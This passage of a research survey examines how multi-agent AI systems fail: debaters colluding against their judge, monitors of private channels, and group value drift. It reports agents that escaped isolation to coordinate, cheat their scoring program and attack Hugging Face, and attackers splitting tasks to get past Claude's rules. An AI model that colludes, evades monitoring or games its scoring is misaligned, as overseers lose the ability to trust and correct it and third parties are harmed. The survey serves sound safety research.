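where $\Phi$ is its score in the debate, $\Psi$ measures its success at an outside goal, and $\lambda$ is the weight it gives to that goal. They analyse a single debater, but the formula also shows why two debaters might cooperate. In a zero-sum debate their two $\Phi$ scores cancel, so their combined total is $\lambda(\Psi_A + \Psi_B)$ if they give their outside goals the same weight. If they want the same thing outside the debate, they can increase this total together, whoever wins.

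A debater can pursue an outside goal without losing or causing a wrong verdict. Many different arguments can win the same debate, so the debater can choose those that also influence the judge's beliefs about something else. Holland and colleagues prove this for a formal kind of debate in which one agent makes a long series of estimates and its opponent may challenge any of them. The judge has to tolerate small errors, which leaves the agent some freedom in every round, and the small effects add up over many rounds. The researchers partly remedy this by checking for errors that persist across several rounds, which narrows the agent's freedom but gives the judge more work.

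Agents with outside goals can also trade losses. If the "yes" agent cares most about the main street and the "no" agent cares most about next week's debate on housing, each could deliberately lose the debate that matters less to it. *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (2020) examines whether stricter rules could expose such a deal, using formal games in which players attack each other's arguments. A corrupt player in these games can hold back an argument or play one that damages its own side. Rules against obviously self-defeating moves catch some of this collusion, but rules strict enough to expose all of it would leave only one possible winner, which would interfere with honest play too. An honest debate about the main street could go either way, so a judge may be unable to tell a deliberate loss from an ordinary one.

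### Copies that reason alike

With a bonus below 1, each agent in a single debate has an incentive to speak up while the other stays silent. Two copies of one model may not have this incentive. A copy might reason that its opponent has the same weights and almost the same prompt, and will therefore make the same choice. The only possible outcomes are then mutual silence, worth $b$, and mutual exposure, worth 0. Any positive bonus makes silence the better choice, even in a single debate and without a message. If the debate is strictly zero-sum, the two outcomes are worth the same, so the copies gain nothing by staying silent.

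Irving and colleagues had a good reason to use copies of the same model, which keeps the debaters evenly matched. If one debater is much stronger, it may tell lies that the other can't refute. Using different models to make coordination harder may therefore make the debate less even.

### Can many different systems keep one another honest?

Eric Drexler argued in 2022 that designers can prevent collusion even among systems far more capable than people. He was responding to the view that several such systems would inevitably act as a single agent, making it pointless to use some to check the others. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the case that collusion becomes harder as the systems' abilities, knowledge and roles become more varied and adversarial, and that adding more systems can make it harder still.

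Collusion is also fragile if a single defector can ruin it, if information flows through only a few channels, and if each system makes one decision without knowing what happened before. Drexler points out that designers often want these conditions anyway, because several independent proposals improve the answer and varied critics catch more mistakes.

As with coverage, extra critics help only if they don't all fail together. If each critic has a 10% chance of exposing a false answer, the answer gets past 20 independent critics about 12% of the time. If the critics are copies that always make the same decision, it gets past them 90% of the time.

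The strongest reply is that if 20 systems much smarter than people would all do better by cooperating, people should not be confident that they can arrange circumstances that prevent it. The systems may predict one another well enough to know which of them will cooperate, and they may find a strategy their designers missed. Drexler answers that this reply assumes what it needs to prove. The original argument is only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so describing an arrangement that fails does not refute it.

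Critics also doubt that real developers will meet the conditions. Leading language models learn from much of the same text, and companies connect them to the internet, where it is hard to restrict whom they communicate with. Drexler's argument fits ordinary judged debate poorly because such debate has only two agents, which are often copies of one model.

The disagreement is about whether each system would rather expose the others than collude with them. A designer can encourage exposure by rewarding it, but only as long as the systems value that reward more than what they could gain by colluding.

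Experiments with pricing agents cast some doubt on whether mixing different models prevents collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) put models from different companies into one market and reports that mixing them does not in itself reduce collusion, even though firms that use the same model should in theory find it easier to settle on a high price and predict one another's reactions. Models of similar ability differed widely in how they behaved toward rivals, and a single participant could determine how high or how stable prices were. Designers should therefore test how particular models behave together instead of assuming that a mixed group is safe.

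### When a group acts as one agent

A group can pursue a goal that none of its members has. To test for this, *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes counting a group as a single agent if an observer can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as the choices of one rational agent with a goal.

One of their examples is a learning algorithm with two parts. The actor chooses actions for which the critic predicts a high reward, and the critic tries only to predict accurately. Neither part aims directly at the real reward, but together they behave as if they did. If the real reward changes, the critic's predictions change, and so do the actor's choices. The test requires this kind of response. Without this requirement, anything could count as an agent, because one can describe even a stone as pursuing a goal for which all outcomes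 are equally good.

By this standard, a well-designed judged debate should itself be a collective agent, because the pair of debaters behaves as if it were looking for the truth even though each one argues to win. If the debaters collude, a goal other than finding the truth would better predict the pair's behaviour.

The test could also help distinguish coordination from a shared blind spot, though Jørgensen and colleagues apply it to learning algorithms and voting rules, not to debaters. Suppose an investigator suspects that both agents ignored the invented survey to protect the council's trust in AI. The investigator could rerun the debate after telling them that the council has already decided never to use AI advice again. If the agents were protecting that trust, they should now expose the survey. If they can't recognise an invented survey, they will miss it again. The test would not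 show whether they had exchanged messages, because it is based only on how they behave.

### Measuring collusion in teams

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures collusion in teams of agents meant to cooperate on tasks such as dividing up software work, scheduling meetings and moving patients through a hospital. It compares a team's total reward with its reward in normal operation, and calculates each agent's regret, which is how much more the agent could have earned by changing its own choice while everyone else's stayed the same. A colluding coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of its members.

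Suppose four agents each choose a job, and A and B have a private channel:

| Agent | Reward in normal operation | Reward with private channel | Best reward available by switching | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| D | 9 | 5 | 8 | 3 |

The team's total falls from 32 to 27, a loss of 5 on the objective it was set. The average regret is 0.5 for A and B and 3 for C and D, which gives the coalition an advantage of 2.5. Neither a team loss nor a coalition advantage implies the other, because a team may lose reward through incompetence alone, and a careful coalition can benefit its members without lowering the total.

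In the main experiment, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they collude. They compared how each of 19 models behaved in the same situations with and without the channel. GPT-5.4 also read the conversations and rated the signs of collusion from 0 to 5.

The coalition's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, and the rating rose by at least one point in two models. When the researchers told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, both counts rose to 15. The 11 models are weak evidence of unprompted collusion, because if the channel had no effect, random variation would still raise the advantage in 11 or more models about a third of the time.

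The paper's appendix confirms this. Across all models, the average advantage rose by 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so the researchers could not detect an effect. The rating rose by 0.51 (0.35 to 0.71), which is statistically significant but small. On one of the rating scales, even a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one of the published messages, an agent with a private channel suggests to another agent that they avoid duplicating each other's work.

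Nakamura and colleagues then tested GPT-4.1 mini in 50 situations instead of 10, and its coalition's advantage rose by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They treat this result as exploratory because they had picked the model for its large effect in the first test.

They also acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication. Two agents that can exchange more messages may coordinate better whether or not anyone else can read the messages. A second channel that the whole team could read would help separate the two effects.

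Agents that plan to collude don't always follow through. The researchers found cases of "collusion on paper", where agents discussed a plan in private and then made choices that didn't serve it. Monitoring only messages would raise false alarms in these cases, while monitoring only results can't distinguish a plan from a coincidence.

A coalition's success also depended on its members' roles. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies succeeded more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments. In a peer debate, the agent that writes the final summary may have similar power, because it can leave out an objection that every other agent supports.

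These experiments can't show how often debaters would collude, because the agents on each team shared a task, had no judge, and earned no reward for exposing one another. Most of the teams also ran on a single model.

### Agents that cooperated against instructions

A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board. In less than a week, they posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

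Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they wanted to fool the program that scored them. A general way to cheat would have helped all of them. They divided up the work, and one agent gave out about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would be useful to the "collective". Some of these already believed the scoring program would disqualify them, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

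The case shows that agents can find a channel their designers didn't intend, and that separate scores alone don't keep them working separately. It doesn't show that debaters in a zero-sum game would collude. The agents had separate tasks and scores, but they weren't competing, and none would have scored higher by reporting the others.

A discussion under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quotes one agent that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part. However, an agent that refuses cannot stop the group unless it can also alert someone who is able to intervene. In a Google DeepMind experiment described in the newsletter Import AI (2026), 100 agents worked on mathematics problems, and cheating suddenly spread through the group. Other agents tried to stop it but lacked the tools.

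There seem to be no comparable experiments on judged debate. A direct test would give two debaters a shared goal outside the debate, let each notice a false claim by the other, and measure how often they expose these claims.

### Safeguards

Using different models makes the debaters less likely to share a blind spot or be able to predict each other exactly. But the pricing experiments suggest that variety alone doesn't prevent collusion, so designers need to combine it with other safeguards.

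Opposed rewards have the strongest theoretical support. There is also some evidence that they work between copies of one model. The solver and critic that Kenton and colleagues trained shared the same weights but became too competitive rather than colluding. Irving and colleagues suggest going further by using a new pair of agents for each step of the debate. An agent rewarded only for its own statement has no reason to defend an earlier agent's lie. But the judge would then have to decide who won each exchange, which can be much harder than judging a whole debate.

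Designers can also make the agents' messages readable to everyone. Nakamura and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4 mini agents instructed to maximise their coalition's reward. A monitor running on the same model read the private channel and reported any side agreements to the whole team. Over 40 pairs of runs, this lowered the coalition's advantage from 3.80 to 0.42, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 6.1. The monitor had instructions to flag every private agreement about who would do which job, so it may have discouraged useful cooperation too. Even a monitor that reads everything may miss some coordination, because agents can communicate covertly in messages that look harmless.

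Independent checking avoids this problem because the checker doesn't need to know whether the agents coordinated. In another test by Nakamura and colleagues, colluding agents spread a false claim about when a colleague was free for meetings. The claim was believed in 8 of 40 cases. When every agent could see a record of the colleague's real availability, it was believed in none of 40, although the colluders sent about as many false messages as before. Such a check works equally well whether a false claim comes from an agreement, tacit collusion or an honest mistake.

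The check only helps if the judge uses it, so Elasky and colleagues recommend testing in advance whether the judge verifies a critic's claims. In the main street example, a council officer could ask for the shoppers' survey and discover that it doesn't exist. No record can settle whether the street would feel livelier without cars, so on that question the council still depends on the debaters having a reason to challenge each other.

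## Does the combined answer hold together?

A group can contradict itself even if each of its agents is consistent. Suppose three agents agree that the council should close the main street if accidents will fall and the shops will keep their trade, and should otherwise leave it open. They judge the two claims as follows:

| | Accidents will fall | Shops will keep their trade | Close the street |
|---|---|---|---|
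| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority votes break the agreed rule, even though each agent's own votes follow it. If the report were compiled from these votes, the council would be told that both conditions for closing the street hold and that the street should stay open anyway.

Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, explain that it arises because different people make up each majority. Here, A and B accept the first claim, A and C accept the second, and only A accepts both. In one of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the loss. Each employee doubts a different condition, so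 all three reject the sacrifice, even though two of the three accept each condition.

Larger groups can have this problem more often. Suppose each agent has a 60% chance of accepting each claim about the main street, independently of the other claim and the other agents. A group of three then contradicts itself as in the table 12% of the time. A group of 101 does so about 96% of the time, because around 60% of its agents accept each claim but only about 36% accept both. Copies that always agree never have this problem, so correlation between agents makes a group more consistent, even though it also makes the group worse at finding answers.

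### Why no voting rule solves it

List and Pettit prove that no procedure for combining judgments can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of views, as long as each agent's own views are complete and consistent.
- It gives every agent equal weight.
- It treats all claims alike, so the group's verdict on a claim depends only on which agents accept that claim.
- The group takes a position on every claim, never accepts both a claim and its denial, and accepts whatever follows from the claims it has accepted.

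The theorem covers groups of two or more agents that judge at least two separate claims and whether both are true. The main street example proves it for three agents. "Accidents will fall", "the shops will keep their trade" and "leave the street open" each have two supporters, so a procedure that treats all agents alike and all claims alike must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them all, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, the group has to close the street, even though closing it requires both of the other claims, which the group rejected.

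This argument also rules out procedures other than majority voting, such as requiring two-thirds support. It doesn't establish how often a contradiction will occur, and a group may vote on many questions without one.

Giving some agents more weight does not help much if the group still decides each claim separately. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010) reports that, under a mild extra condition, the only consistent procedures for a question like this one are oligarchies, in which the group accepts a claim only if every member of a fixed subgroup does. If the subgroup includes all three agents, the group rejects both claims and leaves the street open. This is consistent, but a single sceptic can make the group deny that accidents will fall, even if every other agent expects them to.

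### What each way out gives up

*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) reports that most debate systems end with a majority vote, a judge or a consensus. If the agents vote only on whether to close the street, the group can't contradict itself, but it has no agreed reasons. The council learns that the group voted no, but not whether the group expects more accidents or empty shops.

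If the agents instead vote only on the two claims, the program can work out the conclusion from the results. The council gets a decision with reasons, but it may be one that most agents reject, or even all of them, as in the pay example. The two methods also make different mistakes. Suppose three agents are each right about each claim 70% of the time, with independent errors. These are the chances that the group makes the right decision about the street:

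| True state of affairs | Vote on the claims (%) | Vote on closing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims are true | 61.5 | 48.5 |
| Only one is true | 83.1 | 88.6 |
| Neither is true | 95.3 | 97.7 |

A group that votes on the claims is more likely to close the street when it should than one that votes on the conclusion, but it is also more likely to close it by mistake. A council that could easily reopen the street might prefer to vote on the claims.

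Voting on the claims also requires someone to choose them. List and Pettit point out that people disagree about which propositions are premises and which are conclusions. For example, an agent that is certain the street should stay open might infer that one of the two claims is false. In a debate in ordinary prose, a designer has to list the claims in advance or trust a model to extract them from the arguments.

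A third option is to let one agent write the synthesis. The result will be consistent if the writer is, but the votes may not determine what the writer should conclude. In the main street example, the writer could adopt A's views and close the street, or adopt B's or C's and leave it open. Each choice overrules one majority and contradicts four of the nine individual verdicts, so all three are equally close to the group's views. The writer's own opinion can therefore decide the result. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) prompts such an agent to "determine a single, coherent conclusion", but that instruction doesn't specify which majority to overrule.

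A writer that reads the agents' reasons can still be useful. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) cites experiments in which a summarising model was more accurate than a majority vote on the answers alone, but warns that models may be biased when they judge answers from closely related models. A designer could have two different models write the synthesis from the same votes and ask each to name any majority it overruled. If their conclusions differ, the votes did not settle the question.

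If discussion leads the agents to agree, their combined answer avoids the contradiction. List and Pettit describe a weaker condition that is also enough when the number of agents is odd. It must be possible to arrange the agents in a row so that, for every claim, those who accept it are on one side and those who reject it are on the other. If C also came to doubt that the shops would keep their trade, the order A, B, C would meet this condition. The majority view on each claim would then be that of B, the agent in the middle. But C might have changed its mind only to conform, and the group would then have become consistent by losing an independent opinion.

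The group can also leave some questions open. List and Pettit show that a group judging three connected propositions avoids contradictions if it accepts only those with more than two-thirds support. Nine agents would need seven votes to accept a proposition, and three agents would have to be unanimous. In the main street example, the group would take no position on either claim or on the closure, which reflects its disagreement accurately but doesn't help a council that has to decide by Friday.

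### Averages that do not add up

Averages and medians can contradict one another too. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give an example with three economists who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output (GDP). The third figure should be the product of the first two:

| | Output per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) |
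|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | 3,016 |

Each expert's figures are consistent, but the combined figures are not. Multiplying the median output per worker by the median number of workers gives a GDP of 2,756 billion, while the median GDP forecast is 2,900 billion. Using averages gives 3,090 billion, while the average GDP forecast is 3,016 billion. A panel forecasting the number of visitors to the main street, the amount each will spend and the shops' total sales would face the same problem. It could combine only the forecasts of visitors and spending per visitor, then multiply the results to get total sales. This is the numerical version of voting on the claims.

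Dietrich and List mention combining the inputs of several AI agents as one use for their theory, but few studies seem to have directly tested whether the answers of language-model groups are logically consistent. The closest is *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), in which panels of three model judges decided whether a body of evidence supported a claim. The judges could report that the evidence conflicted, but the panels often picked a side anyway. In almost half of these cases, one judge had reported the conflict and the other two had outvoted it. The vote therefore hid a contradiction in the evidence rather than creating one in the group's answer.

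Researchers could test this more directly, and at low cost, by having a panel vote on several claims and on a conclusion that depends on them, then counting how often the majority answers contradict one another. They would also have to check each agent's answers for consistency, since the theorem assumes that every agent is consistent and language models may not be.

### Answers that change from run to run

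A group's answer can also be incoherent in that it changes from one run of the program to the next. In Sela's repeated debates about housing, for example, rent control won some runs and public housing won others.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this kind of incoherence by running a model many times on the same question and splitting its error into two parts:

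$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around that average. The total error is the squared bias plus the variance, and incoherence can be measured as the variance's share of that total. Suppose the main street would gain 10% more visitors, and a model's forecasts average 8% with a variance of 6. Its error is $4 + 6 = 10$, so its incoherence is 60%. A second model whose forecasts average 9% with a variance of 3 has an error of $1 + 3 = 4$, but an incoherence of 75%. A more accurate model can therefore be more incoherent by this measure.

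Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions explain only part of this, because longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent, though about as accurate as shorter ones. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy.

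Averaging reduces variance but not bias. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to the group size, while the bias stayed the same. For the first model in the example, averaging five independent forecasts would lower the variance from 6 to 1.2 but leave the squared bias at 4.

Agents in a debate are not independent in this way, because they read one another's messages. A persuasive mistake in one run can push all of them in the same direction. If $K$ answers each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their average has variance

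$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

With five agents and a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the average forecast is $0.68\sigma^2$, compared with $0.2\sigma^2$ for five independent agents. In the example, the standard deviation of the forecast would shrink only from 2.4 percentage points to 2.0. Adding more agents could not reduce the variance below $0.6\sigma^2$. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) uses the general form of Batra and colleagues' formula for effective voters, $K/(1+(K-1)\rho)$. By this formula, the five agents are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

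The value of $\rho$ depends on what the researchers compare. Samples from one model can be independent on each question and still share that model's weak spots across a set of questions, so averaging them makes each answer less variable but not much more accurate.

Fortuna and Bertalanič observed this on Fermi problems, which ask for rough numerical estimates. Bias shared by all the samples from a model accounted for about 87% of the squared error, so averaging reduced the error by only about 6%. A single agent came within a factor of ten of the reference answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 33.4% for the average of 30 agents. At least one of the 30 agents was that close on 57.3% of the problems, but averaging can't identify which one. A team of five different models did better than its members, presumably because their biases partly cancelled out.

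Panels of different models can also contain fewer independent opinions than they appear to. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine model judges gave only about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. The panel was at most negligibly better than its best member.

Yes-or-no verdicts can change from run to run even when the agents are independent. If one agent recommends closing the street 60% of the time, two runs give different verdicts 48% of the time. With a majority vote among five independent agents, they differ 43% of the time, and with 25 agents, 26% of the time. A council that runs the program only once wouldn't know that the next run might recommend the opposite.

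### Where failed runs go wrong

Groups also produce faulty answers because of mistakes in how the agents work together. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a list of such failures that Cemri and colleagues compiled in 2025. The main categories are flaws in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and missing checks. Contradictory instructions can cause the first kind, for example if one agent is told that the permit bays on the main street are fixed and another is told that it can move them.

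One of the paper's forecasting cases failed because later agents in a sequence gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another case, agents trying to reach consensus settled on a midpoint. The paper describes this as closest to a failure in which agents interpret the same target differently. For example, a compromise between forecasts of visitor numbers and forecasts of sales would not be a forecast of either.

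The list also includes lost context, such as when an agent loses the conversation history. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries* (2026) notes that this failure requires a shared process and doesn't arise when each agent keeps its own context. Even with separate contexts, agents can still drop facts they have already stated when they rewrite their posts.

The newest and largest count of failures in debates comes from Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They ran 7,300 tasks, including medical, financial and programming questions, and examined 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. A model labelled the failures, and each debate could have several. The agents failed to correct a mistake in 94.9% of these debates, and something went wrong in how they reached agreement in 83.4%. They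 kept a wrong interpretation of the question despite a correction in 62.1%, agreed too early in 59.6%, and had problems with a moderator or hierarchy in 42.9%.

The first figure is less informative than it looks, because any debate that ends with a wrong answer has failed to correct a mistake. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful:

| Problem | Successful debates (%) | Failed debates (%) |
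|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35 | 35 |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39 | 38 |
| Poor coordination | 14 | 53 |
| Agreement reached too early | 20 | 71 |
| Wrong interpretation kept | 8 | 60 |
| Majority switching back and forth | 14 | 29 |

Reasoning mistakes were equally common in failed and successful debates, so the difference apparently lay in how the agents responded to them. But the labelling exaggerates some of the contrast. The model that labelled the failed debates was told they had failed and looked for reasons, while the model that labelled the successful debates was not told the outcome. Pitre and colleagues therefore interpret only the large differences.

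After agreeing too early, agents were 2.8 times as likely to ignore the result of a calculation or search as agents at the same stage of other debates. This doesn't prove that the early agreement caused the neglect, since a hard question could lead to both.

Pitre and colleagues also compared designs on the same questions. On two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, giving the agents access to the evidence reduced wrong answers from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Adding a supervisor made the majority less likely to switch back and forth, but the final answers were wrong about as often as without one.

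## Does a group of well-behaved agents behave well?

A group can also show value drift, acting on values that differ from those its members show individually. Its answer may be capable and consistent, yet one that each member would have rejected if working alone. This can happen when dividing a task separates the work from the rules that should govern it, when agents talk one another into new judgments, or when a group with many proposals chooses the boldest because it appears to offer the most.

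Suppose the council asks a team of agents to raise sales on the main street. One agent forecasts revenue, another redraws the street and a third writes the report. If nobody tells the second agent to keep the permit bays, it may replace them with café tables, even though any of the three would have kept the bays if it had handled the whole job.

### More profitable and less ethical

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. In the main experiments, the teams and the single agents all used Claude Opus 4.1.

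Ten of the tasks were requests to a consultancy, modelled on cases where US federal agencies had acted against companies or individuals. In one, a bank wants 25% more profit from consumer loans within 18 months and mentions that its most profitable customers often include poorer households and certain minorities, who refinance or pay late fees more often. On the consultancy teams, managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the proposal. The single agent received a list of the team's roles and had to imagine their discussion before writing, so role-playing alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

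Seven models scored each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics, using ethical criteria from the constitution that Anthropic publishes as a standard for Claude's behaviour. Teams scored higher than single agents on business value but 2.92 points lower on ethics. This was partly because single agents refused more often, and refusals received almost full marks for ethics. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

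For the bank, a single agent refused to target vulnerable customers and suggested transparent fees and financial education instead. Its proposal scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business value. A team proposed to seek customers in areas where households earn less than $45,000, sell them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and prepare documents to defend the practice to regulators. The team's proposal scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business value.

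Model graders might prefer cautious wording, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out. The raters didn't know whether a team or a single agent had written each proposal. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 for ethics and teams 0.38. The models had given the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. Only one person rated each proposal, so the study can't show how much the raters would have agreed.

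In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software, and the researchers measured what it did. One program had to pick 50 news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation. The researchers had made misinformation more popular than real news. The other program decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. On average, the teams' programs attracted more views and saved more money, but they recommended more misinformation and missed more cases of sepsis.

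### When nobody sees the whole task

When a manager divides a task and leaves a rule out of an agent's instructions, that agent may never learn about the rule. In the consultancy transcripts, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents assigned to financial projections or web searches contributed without considering them. Agents working alone saw the whole request and always discussed its ethics.

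One of the news programs shows how far the parts can diverge. An agent wrote documentation that promised to minimise misinformation, while another wrote the ranking formula

$$\text{priority} = 0.7\,m + 0.3\,c,$$

where $m$ is an article's misinformation score and $c$ is the program's confidence in its assessment. The formula therefore put the most suspicious articles at the top. Misinformation made up 88% of the recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent whose own formula penalised it. Neither met the required limit of 5%, but the team's program attracted 4.1 million views and the single agent's 2.7 million.

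The second agent may have thought the program was meant to find misinformation for moderators to review, rather than valuing views over truth. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a failure of competence can produce an unethical result, and their scores can't distinguish such a failure from a change in priorities. The harm is the same either way, but clearer instructions are the remedy only for a misunderstanding.

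People can also divide a task to get around an agent's rules. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a hacking group that had Claude split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and then gave these to other Claude agents. Each agent could do its task without knowingly breaking its rules. The paper also cites research by Makins and colleagues in which monitoring each agent separately failed to stop such attacks.

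### Moral judgments after discussion

Agents that all see the whole question can still reach a judgment together that they wouldn't have reached alone. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas in which harming one person would help several others. Each model rated how acceptable the harm was on a scale from 1 to 7. Copies of the same model then discussed the dilemmas in pairs or groups of three for six rounds, and each copy gave a final rating privately.

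After discussion, all six models rated it more acceptable to harm someone directly, for example by pushing one person to their death to save five. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high in groups as for single agents. Gemma 3 changed the most, with odds 5.2 times as high, while GPT-4.1 changed significantly only in groups of three. Ratings of less direct harm, such as flipping a switch that kills one person to save several, did not change significantly.

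Human groups shift in the same direction, and a recent study attributes this to greater attention to consequences. What changes in the models is less clear. On a separate questionnaire, five of the six models became significantly more willing to accept harm as a means to a good end. Keshmirian and colleagues also report that groups became more impartial, giving strangers the same weight as people close to them, but their results for five of the six models show a change in the opposite direction.

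The single agents gave their ratings without six further rounds of reflection, so some of the shift may come from reconsidering rather than discussion. Models often change their answers when merely asked again, as Hao and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions.

A more utilitarian judgment isn't necessarily worse, and some people would prefer it. But a hospital that chose a model because it refused to sacrifice one patient to save several others would want to know that three copies of it together might decide differently.

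### Do groups of agents become more extreme?

Discussion can push people further in the direction their group already favours, which psychologists call group polarisation. Agents don't seem to do this by default. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), discussion shifted opinions by an average of −0.09 points on the rating scale across 24 configurations. The standard deviation between configurations was 0.56, so chance could easily explain an average this small. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues had neutral agents talk for 30 rounds, and opinions converged in every group. But in their subsidy debates, GPT-4.1 agents that already favoured subsidies became more extreme.

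A group can also settle on a position outside the range of its members' first opinions. If three agents rate a street plan 4, 5 and 6, and each revises its rating by averaging its own view with the others', every rating stays between 4 and 6, however they weight the views. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that groups from some model families move outside their starting range. A pull towards the model's own opinion could cause this, since Wan and colleagues found that a group's majority often matched what the model said when asked directly.

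Agents may also be easier to influence than people. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared human and AI groups on a card-selection task and found that agents' choices followed their peers' more closely than people's did. Berjawi (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, placed a minority of agents with fixed, biased opinions among neutral ones. The agents' written justifications became very similar even in groups whose numerical opinions moved only moderately. Someone who read only the transcript could therefore overestimate how far the minority had persuaded the others.

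Some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. Anderson cautions that agents were unlikely to find the shared message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The group may have helped them justify something they were inclined to do anyway.

### How group size changes the outcome

The effect of discussion can also depend on how many agents take part. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) tested this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of two words. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters. Nothing rewards agreement across the whole group, but almost every group ends up using a single word.

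An agent's memory can take only 1,365 forms, so the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory. They used these probabilities to simulate groups of thousands of agents, because asking a language model for every choice would have been impractical, and checked the results against games played by the models themselves. They used four models and eleven pairs of words, including "her" and "his".

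In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes created one where they had none, and sometimes reversed it. When the choice was between "her" and "his", single agents from all four models had nearly the same initial tendency, but groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his".

Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of a hundred 98%, and groups of a thousand practically always. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more reversed this preference, so testing only one agent or a group of three would have missed the reversal.

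Chance matters more in a small group. If three agents each pick one of two words at random, the share choosing a given word typically differs from half by about 29 percentage points. With a thousand agents, it differs by only 1.6 points. An accidental lead in a small group can decide the outcome because the agents remember and adapt to it. In a large group, such accidents mostly cancel out, so even a slight tendency in how the model reacts to its memories can decide the outcome.

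Flint and colleagues describe very large groups with an equation. Let $x_k$ be the share of agents with memory $k$, and $P_k(i,j)$ the probability that an agent with memory $i$ has memory $k$ after meeting an agent with memory $j$. Then

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + \sum_i\sum_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j).$$

The first term subtracts the agents whose memory changes, and the second adds those that end up with memory $k$. The equation contains no randomness, so groups with the same starting point always develop the same way. Real groups become this predictable at sizes ranging from two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

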